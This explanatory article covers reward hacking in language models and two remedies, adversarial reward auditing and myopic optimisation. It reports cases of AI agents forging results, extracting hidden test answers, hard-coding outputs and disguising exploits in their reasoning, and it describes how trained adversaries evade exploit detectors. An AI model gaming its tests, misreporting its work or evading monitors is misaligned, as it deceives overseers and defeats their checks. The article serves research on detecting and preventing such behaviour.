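# Adversarial reward auditing and myopic optimisation against reward hacking: how they work and when they fail

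## Reward hacking and the two remedies examined

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score on the measure used to train or grade it while defeating that measure's purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent, using the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had to take a dataset through five steps, from cleaning the data to training and evaluating a model. A script checked each submission for a report with three accuracy figures and a file with the trained model's name. The agent read the script, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted made-up but plausible figures with an empty file. The submission passed every automated check, but a separate grader exposed the forgery by recomputing the results on hidden data. In its reasoning, the agent had described the forgery as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

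### The reward that training optimises

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system produces outputs or takes actions, a scoring rule turns them into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output or action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the output is a response.

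Designers can rarely write down what makes a response good, so they often train a second model, the reward model, on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. For programming tasks, a suite of automatic tests often replaces the reward model. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward, which is the quality the designers have in mind.

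An exploit is a particular behaviour that gains high proxy reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. The last condition comes from the definition that *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adopts, and it matters because an exploit that nobody has noticed still counts as one.

The standard objective for training a language model against a reward model is to find the policy π that maximises

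E[r̃(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is the response that π generates, r̃ is the proxy reward, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting from its starting model π₀. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π puts probability on responses that π₀ would seldom generate. The number β scales the penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that training has made twice as probable has a penalty of 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07 units of reward.

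The penalty is used because a reward model's scores tend to be most reliable on text like its training data, which usually resembles the starting model's output. But it penalises all drift from the starting model, towards better answers as much as towards exploits. The exact solution of the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r̃(x, y)/β). If an exploit scores one point more than an honest response and β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest response by e¹⁰, about 22,000. An exploit that the starting model used once for every 10,000 honest responses would then be about twice as common as they are. A larger β reduces this factor, but it does so equally for a real improvement worth one point.

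*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a proxy can be incomplete but harmless. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, since no choice of rooms that scores higher on it leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. The safe case depends on the robot having a short list of fixed plans. Once every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does,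 or if one of the two rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a higher proxy score could ever mean a worse result, whether or not training would lead to that result.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied overoptimisation in language models, which they define as optimising a proxy so hard that true quality suffers. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses and held out a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised GPT-3-type policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. As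 training proceeded, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For RL, the gold score, measured relative to the starting model's, fitted d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. This formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the fit held that far out, the policy would be no better than when training began, although its proxy score would be higher than ever.

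Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model the score was the same with or without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

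If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise would not explain the fall. Selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise true quality on average, though more slowly, by half a point for each point of proxy score if noise and quality varied equally. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise had a different distribution or some other mechanism was at work. One candidate is systematic error, in which the reward model repeatedly overrates a certain kind of response, and an adversary could search for such responses.

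These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier RL experiments in which the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

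The point on such a curve where reward hacking begins depends partly on the definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the region where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, from the peak onwards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term reward hacking for a policy whose true reward has dropped below that of the policy it started from, so a policy could lose most of its gain in true reward and not qualify. The behavioural definition given earlier is broader than both because it includes a policy that picks up an exploit while its average quality is still improving.

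### Reward hacking in current models

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered reward hacking when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

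The time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

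Evaluating a finished model can show that it reward hacks but reveals little about why. In Thaman's comparison of 13 models from four developers, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was then trained mainly on demonstrations, exploited in 0.6% of runs. RL is the likely cause of the difference, but this isn't proven because all of the training after pretraining differed between the two models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it reports on the training itself. RL on coding tasks produced reward hacking in all four base models, although they had already been told about the test environment's weak points, either in the prompt or through earlier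 training on synthetic documents.

Newer work suggests that the problem extends well beyond one OpenAI model. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found hacking rates from 16.3% to 82.5%, depending on the kind of task. The lowest rate partly reflects the counting rule. Agents on that task frequently read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models, but the judge did not count this alone as hacking. *BenchShield* (September 2026) reported exploits in 314 of 456 agent runs, though this is not an estimate for agents in general. The exploits typically came after a stretch of legitimate work, so neither a scan at the start nor a check of the final answer would catch them.

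In November, Gui (2026) went further in *Coding or Cheating?* and sealed the environment so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every frontier coding model tested still searched for it. The models looked for the original fix in the repository's history, then in the version-control system's internal storage, then in the rest of the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answer did leak.

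There is some evidence of improvement. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test OpenAI designed after one of its security incidents, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of cases. The result is OpenAI's own, and staying within a permitted target is a narrower requirement than earning a score honestly.

### Single-step and multi-step exploits

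Farquhar and colleagues divide exploits by how many actions they need. A single-step exploit takes one rewarded action. For example, a model that knows a program's test cases can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without computing it. A multi-step exploit needs at least two actions, none of which is sufficient alone. If the model writes the tests before the program, it can write correct but very easy tests, then a program that passes them but fails at the real problem. The easy tests earn no extra reward until the model writes the program, and the bad program would fail thorough tests.

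The designer partly decides what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. The forged submission described at the start needed both a false report and an empty model file. This exploit is single-step if the agent creates both with one command, and multi-step if it uses separate commands and sees the system's reply in between. Longer steps make more exploits single-step, but they also give the overseer more to judge at once. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

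### The reasoning behind each remedy

Auditing assumes that a determined search can find a reward model's systematic errors. An adversary looks for bad responses that score well, and the designers use them to retrain the reward model or to withhold reward from similar responses. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, one policy (the Hacker) learns to find exploits and a classifier (the Auditor) learns to detect them. For auditing to work, the search has to find the exploits that the policy would otherwise find, and a person or system has to recognise them as exploits. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the ability to recognise exploits will keep up with the capability of AI systems. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and only later understood to be brilliant; a harmful strategy could be just as hard to recognise. Farquhar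 and colleagues add that training against a detector may teach an agent to evade it. In their hypothetical example, an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner no longer catches it.

Myopic optimisation does not require anyone to recognise a multi-step exploit. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the reward that follows it in the episode, which makes it worthwhile to set up later rewards. Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.8 for being valid, and that the program written afterwards earns 1.0 against the easy tests and 0.4 against the thorough ones. Ordinary RL credits the easy tests with 1.8 and the thorough ones with 1.2. With an optimisation horizon of one step, both get 0.8, so training does not favour the easy ones. However, useful preparation also loses credit for later reward. To compensate, MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, adds non-myopic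 approval, an immediate reward based on an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will prove. A brilliant plan that the overseer cannot foresee gets no extra reward. Single-step exploits are still rewarded as much as before, including any that make an action look more useful than it is.

### What can happen to an exploit

The simplest result of a remedy is that the exploit remains. We should expect this when the remedy does not change the incentive to exploit. For example, a myopically trained model can still hard-code the answers to its tests.

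Exploits can also take a less visible form. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, prompts that forbade hacking delayed it and made it rarer but didn't prevent it. The models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did, so monitoring the reasoning alone would have undercounted exploits. METR similarly worries that if future models show far less overt misbehaviour, the reason may be that they have learned to evade detection.

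Designers want the exploit to disappear while the model still learns the task. Showing that this has happened requires a measure of true performance that the policy cannot influence, such as held-out tests. Thaman's experiment, which closed loopholes in the test environment without retraining the models, meets that standard. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models solved as many tasks as before.

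Finally, an exploit can disappear because the policy learned little of anything. With a high enough β in the training objective, for example, the policy barely moves from its starting model, so if that model never used the exploit, the trained one will hardly use it either. Counting exploits alone would make such a run look like a success, so an experimenter also has to check how much the policy improved on the intended task compared with its starting model.

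## Retraining a reward model on the exploits an adversary finds

The most direct form of auditing is to retrain the reward model on the bad responses that an adversary finds. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 looking for responses on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. That proposal was not implemented, and paying people to check every candidate would have been expensive. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, replaced the annotators with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and the other scores badly.

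### How Adv-RM finds exploits and trains on them

Call the reward model under attack R₁ and the second one R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary is a policy that starts as a copy of an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and learns by RL. For a response y to a prompt x, its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

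T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's responses to the prompt. The constant C is meant to be large enough that missing this threshold always brings less reward than passing it. The adversary therefore has to beat the average on R₁, and once it does, it can increase its reward by lowering its score on R₂.

Bukharin and colleagues first considered maximising the gap between the two scores. But the gap can also be wide when one model rates a response as good and the other rates it as excellent, which doesn't make the response an exploit. A weight λ above 1 makes a low score from R₂ count for more than a high score from R₁. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12, so the adversary mostly searches for responses that R₂ rates as terrible and R₁ rates as at least slightly better than usual. In a simulated test, setting the two weights equal cut the attack's success rate from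 93% to 16%. Removing the threshold cut it to zero, presumably because the adversary could then earn its reward with responses that both models rated badly.

A filter then keeps only the responses that R₁ scores above T(x) and for which R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses. If R₁ − λR₂ were normally distributed across the starting model's responses, about one in 40 of those responses would pass the second test.

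Each response that survives becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is one of the starting model's responses to the same prompt, chosen from those that R₁ scores above their average. No person labels the pair. If R₁ gives the ordinary response 0.5 and the exploit 1.5, the Bradley-Terry model implies only a 27% chance that people would prefer the ordinary response. Training on the pair raises that figure. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, and the researchers guess that this was because the exploits were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them.

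### The attacks and the training that followed

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark, RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's response above an alternative while a judge preferred the alternative. The success rates were:

| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
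|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues claim success rates above 80% in their introduction, which is a little generous. The human figures come from four annotators and 50 pairs per method, with standard errors of five to six points for the two Nemotron models. The 24% is harder to interpret. They suggest that a language model judge may also misjudge the exploits, which is plausible, but they relied on Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 to measure quality in their later training runs.

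Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to text without punctuation. Exploits of one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

Ordinary training does not reach these exploits first. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the policies' responses as successful attacks. In the simulated test, responses from such a policy were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. So it was unclear whether teaching a reward model to reject gibberish would help an ordinary policy.

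With real preference data, policies trained against a reward model retrained with Adv-RM stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the simulated setting, which used a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main gain was that quality held up afterwards. A simpler method called RRM, which augments the preference data with responses taken from other prompts, also did well, so some of the benefit may come from training the reward model on a wider range of bad text. Training with Adv-RM was still more stable than with RRM. The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, where the retrained model scored 84.0 and the conventional one 83.3. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adversarial Reward Auditing has since used Adv-RM as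 a baseline.

### When two reward models agree on an exploit

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of error, because preference data constrains a reward model only on responses like those in the data. On other responses, two models that fit the data equally well can give very different scores, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?*, before Adv-RM existed. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each model was then used to select the highest-scoring of 64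 summaries. The selected summaries scored 2.88 on average from the model that selected them, 2.63 from other models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The selecting model's errors had therefore inflated the scores, and models from the same pretraining run shared some of those errors.

A made-up example shows what this means for a search like Adv-RM's. Let the threshold T(x) be 0 and λ be 10, and consider three responses to one prompt:

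| Response | True quality | R₁ | R₂ | Average of R₁ and R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 |
| Answer with gibberish in the middle | −3.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 26.5 |
| Long list that misses the question | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −16.0 |

If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary responses, R₁ − 10R₂ has a standard deviation of about 9.1, and the filter's cut-off is about 17.9. The gibberish easily exceeds this and goes into the retraining data. The list is also an exploit, and R₁ overrates it by more than a standard deviation relative to the good answer, but R₂ overrates it in the same way. From the scores alone, the list looks like an outstanding answer. The adversary's reward for the list is −16, less than it would get for the good answer, so RL steers the adversary away from the list.

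Using both models as the reward has the same weakness. A policy trained on the average of their scores would avoid the gibberish but produce the list rather than the good answer. Subtracting the standard deviation of the two scores, a common way to penalise disagreement, lowers the list's average by only 0.1, so the list still scores well above the good answer.

Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects in practice. They used single reward models and ensembles of five to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared pretraining, and 90.0% when they were pretrained separately. In RL, separately pretrained ensembles were also the least likely to let quality fall while the training reward rose. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same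 preferences, and a judge that was not trained on them detected more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded, and described five. Policies trained to be helpful used lists in about half of their answers, though only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data did. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers explain that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty there.

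Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, reached a more cautious conclusion than *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used simulated ones. Some later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several scoring heads share one underlying network, but these heads are likely to share more errors.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses an exploit if all its reward models overrate it. In their simulated experiments, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they could easily share mistakes. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold quality score was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's. Strong disagreement is therefore good evidence of an error, but a response may still be flawed when the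 models agree.

### Testing an overseer against a flawless reference

An adversary with a perfect second scorer could exploit every error in the first. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, built such a case in a word game. It was designed to test overseers and did not repair the errors in the first scorer.

The game is a simplified version of CodeNames. The policy, a small Llama 2 model, gets six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed by then. In the basic version, an overseer written in Python estimates this score, and the estimate is the policy's reward. Some overseers have deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, and a biased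 one halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words, so both tend to overestimate. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words and tends to underestimate.

The experimenters then changed the reward to favour clues that the flawed overseer scored well and a flawless one scored badly. The change has no effect where the two overseers agree, so it pushes the policy only towards bad clues that the flawed overseer overrates, not towards bad clues in general.

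With a flawless overseer, the policy reached a true score of 3.29. With the negligent overseer, it reached 2.78, while the overseer's estimate was 4.22. Adding the adversarial incentive lowered the true score to 1.73, but the estimate fell only to 4.00. The negligent overseer could barely tell these two policies apart, and ordinary training had settled on the better one, so a run without the incentive would have made this overseer look safer than it was.

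Two forms of assistance helped. In consultancy, the policy names the good words its clue is aimed at, so the overseer only has to check those. In criticism, a second model names a bad word that the program would guess too early. With criticism, the negligent overseer's policy scored 2.95, and 2.87 under the adversarial incentive. The experimenters point out that their code guarantees that assistance can compensate for flaws in this way, because each form either removes a given flaw completely or leaves it untouched, and neither removes bias.

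Consultancy does not fix negligence, but it seemed to make the flaw harder to exploit. The incentive lowered the true score only from 2.70 to 2.35. But when the experimenters replaced the Llama model with a program that sampled many clues and kept the one with the highest reward, the score fell from 2.16 to 1.09. Some of the apparent robustness probably came from the Llama model not being very good at finding exploits. The study is also small, with one training run per condition, and the experimenters doubt that the runs had fully converged. A commenter added that critiquing is easy in this game, because the best possible critique names the word that determines the true score and so can't be both persuasive and misleading.

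The test depends on a flawless reference overseer, which exists here because the game has a computable score. Open-ended responses have no such reference, so designers have to use another fallible judge.

### What happens after a one-time repair

A repaired reward model is still a fixed target, and the next policy optimises against any errors the search missed. In the example above, retraining on the gibberish would lower its score but might leave the list at 2.0, one point ahead of the good answer, so training would still favour the list. R₁ also scored the list above the gibberish before retraining, so the search would have removed the exploit that earned less reward.

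Real reward models show similar gaps. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited rejected responses until a reward model scored them above the preferred ones. Training the reward model against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which words to swap, cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. Swaps suggested by a separate language model still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed an average of 76 edits, up from 49. Training on several attacks at once protected against more of them, but the language model's swaps succeeded just as often.

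The protection was imperfect but still useful. Policies trained with the more robust reward model beat policies trained with an ordinary one in 46% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and lost in 40% to 43%, depending on the settings. They also drifted less from the starting model. This is unlikely to be because they learned less, since they beat the starting model slightly more often than the ordinary policies did.

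The obvious response is to retrain the reward model repeatedly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues for this in models that check reasoning step by step, because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new ones and falls behind as the model it checks improves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining without a dedicated adversary. In each of four rounds, they collected simulated preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy against it. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting model. By the fourth, the variants that restarted each policy from the starting model avoided this collapse. But most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in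 every variant. The models were small by current standards, with 70 to 410 million parameters, so larger ones may need a different number of rounds.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from the initial model in every round and training on all the preferences collected so far. Policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model. Fixing the reward model can therefore come too late for a policy that has already learned the exploit, which is a reason to look for errors while the policy is still training.

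## Adversarial Reward Auditing: training a Hacker and an Auditor

Like Adv-RM, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) uses an adversary to search for exploits, but it leaves the reward model unchanged. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier to recognise exploits and use it to withhold reward.

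The method has two stages. In Stage 1, a policy called the Hacker learns to find responses that the reward model overrates, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to tell those responses from good ones. In Stage 2, a new policy trains on the proxy reward multiplied by a factor that depends on the Auditor's output. The reward model's parameters stay fixed in both stages.

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), length bias (padding a response because the reward model favours long ones) and code gaming (hard-coding outputs or tampering with tests instead of solving the problem).

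### What the Auditor reads

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called activations. Its last layer, the reward head, reduces the list to a single score. The Auditor is a small neural network with 25 to 50 million parameters. Its only input is the activations just before the reward head, 4,096 numbers per response, so it has no access to the text. Its output A, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the response is genuine and not an exploit.

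The Auditor reads activations because two responses can get the same score for different reasons. An accurate answer and a flattering one might both score 0.9, yet differ in many of the 4,096 activation values. Beigi and colleagues found some support for this. An Auditor trained with only the simpler of its two losses had an average AUC of 0.76, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine response gets a higher A than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing would give 0.5. So the activations contain information about exploits that the score alone does not. But the Auditor can only use distinctions that the reward model already makes internally, so an honest answer and a flattering one that produce the same activations get the same A.

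### Choosing examples to train the Auditor

The Auditor needs examples of both classes. The genuine examples are the preferred responses in the human preference data. People sometimes prefer a flattering or padded response, so Beigi and colleagues also check these examples against a measure of true performance for each task. Without that check, the Auditor could learn to accept the same errors the reward model learned from the data.

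Finding examples of exploits is harder because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, and labelling them all as exploits would teach the Auditor to reject good responses. Beigi and colleagues therefore compute a score S, which combines two quantities, for each Hacker response and use it to decide which responses become negative examples.

The first, G, is the excess reward. It measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response to the same prompt, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses:

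G = max(0, (R_hacker − R_preferred) / |R_preferred − R_rejected|)

The second, C, is the alignment with the local preference direction. Treat each response's activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The arrow from the rejected response to the preferred one shows how the reward model represents the improvement that people chose. A second arrow runs from the rejected response to the Hacker's. C is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A small constant in both denominators prevents division by zero. The two quantities combine as

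S = (1 − C) · G

Suppose the preferred response scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.4 and the Hacker's 1.0. Then G is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If C is 0.1, S is 0.45, and the Hacker's response is a strong candidate for a negative example. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.05, because the Hacker's response seems to have got its extra reward in the same way as the preferred one.

In a two-dimensional example, the rejected response is at (0, 0) and the preferred one is at (1, 0). A Hacker response at (0.2, 2) has moved a long way, but almost none of that movement is towards the preferred response, so C is about 0.1. A response at (2, 1) has moved further than the preferred one in mostly the same direction, so C is about 0.9.

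This filter needs no human labels, but it can both miss exploits and flag legitimate responses. A single pair of responses defines the preference direction for each prompt. If the preferred response was better because it was more polite, a Hacker response that is better because it is more accurate could have a low C and count as an exploit. G is also unstable when the reward model scores the preferred and rejected responses almost equally. With a gap of 0.01 between them, an excess of 0.05 gives a G of 5.

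The opposite mistake is to miss an exploit. If people chose the longer of two answers because it contained more information, padding an answer might move the activations in much the same direction, so S would stay low. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction, or caused by faults in the preference data, may need other fixes.

Another difficulty is that the Auditor might learn to recognise the Hacker's style instead of its exploits, because all the negative examples come from the Hacker and all the positive ones from the preference data. Beigi and colleagues draw the prompts for both classes from the same distribution, which stops the Auditor from relying on the topic, but it could still rely on style. An Auditor that relied heavily on style would probably also give low scores to honest responses from the Stage 2 policy, since the policy and the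 Hacker start from the same model. The policy's performance on its intended task is therefore an indirect check on this problem.

### The Auditor's two losses

The Auditor is trained mainly to reduce a loss called binary cross-entropy, which is −log A for a genuine response and −log(1 − A) for an exploit. If the Auditor gives an exploit an A of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.22 for an A of 0.2. This loss makes A usable as a probability, which matters because Stage 2 multiplies the reward by a power of A.

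The second is a contrastive loss, which acts on the Auditor's own last hidden layer. That layer represents each response as a vector, rescaled to length 1. For a response i and another response s of the same class, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₛ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

Here zᵢ and zₛ are the two vectors, and the sum runs over every other response in the batch. The loss falls when responses of the same class move closer together and those of different classes move apart. The temperature τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. A response with a similarity of 0.9 contributes about 55 times (e⁴) as much to the sum as one with a similarity of 0.5. The contrastive loss is averaged over the pairs for each response, multiplied by 0.1 and added to the cross-entropy.

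Beigi and colleagues compared the two losses on the same negative examples. Cross-entropy alone gave an average AUC of 0.76, the contrastive loss alone gave 0.73, and the combination gave 0.82. According to them, the contrastive loss did poorly alone because it separates the classes without calibrating the probability that reward gating needs. The combination was also sensitive to its settings. With a contrastive weight of 0.5, its AUC dropped to 0.75, slightly below cross-entropy alone.

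### What the Hacker optimises

The Hacker begins as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, a model trained on demonstrations but not yet by RL. It then learns by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. Its objective is to maximise the average of

R(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y) − β · KL

R is the frozen reward model's score. The second term penalises detection, because its logarithm is zero when A is 1 and falls without limit as A approaches zero. With λ at 0.5, the value Beigi and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.05 when A is 0.9, 1.15 when A is 0.1, and 2.3 when A is 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an exploit that the Auditor clearly recognises scores lower than almost any response that it accepts. To score higher, the Hacker has to find a different exploit or change the response so that its activations look genuine.

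The KL penalty (β = 0.1) keeps the Hacker's responses close to plausible language, unlike the gibberish that Adv-RM's adversary found. This makes the Hacker more likely to find the exploits that the Stage 2 policy would find. When Beigi and colleagues halved the penalty, the Auditor's average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.79.

The weight λ also involves a trade-off. At 0.1, the Hacker had little incentive to evade detection, and the resulting Auditor's AUC was 0.75. At 1.0, the AUC returned to 0.82 and the Stage 2 policy exploited slightly less than at the default, but its helpfulness score dropped from 78.6 to 73.9. So part of the reduction in exploits at the higher weight may have come with a loss of useful behaviour.

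### Keeping the Hacker and Auditor in step

Training the Hacker and the Auditor against each other can fail if the Auditor improves too quickly, because it then rejects everything the Hacker produces, and the Hacker learns little about which changes would help. Training can also fail if the Auditor improves too slowly, because the Hacker can keep using one exploit that the Auditor has not learned to detect.

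For the first 200 steps, Beigi and colleagues update the Auditor once for every five updates of the Hacker. Removing this warm-up lowered the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.77. After the warm-up, they use what they call confidence-gated updates, updating the Auditor only while the average A of the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5. Otherwise the Auditor stays fixed, which gives the Hacker time to catch up. One weakness of this rule is that the average can also be high because the Hacker is writing good answers, and the S score then has to keep those answers out of the negative examples.

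The Auditor may also forget old exploits. The Hacker may abandon an exploit once the Auditor detects it, and if the Auditor then trains only on the latest responses, it may lose the ability to recognise that exploit. The Hacker could then return to it, and the cycle could repeat. To prevent this, a replay buffer stores up to 1,000 earlier responses. A response enters the buffer only if its S score is high and the Auditor still rates it as genuine. When the buffer is full, new responses replace those that the Auditor now detects easily. Each training batch mixes responses from the current Hacker with old ones from the buffer. A buffer of 250 responses lowered the AUC to 0.77, but 2,000 did no better than 1,000.

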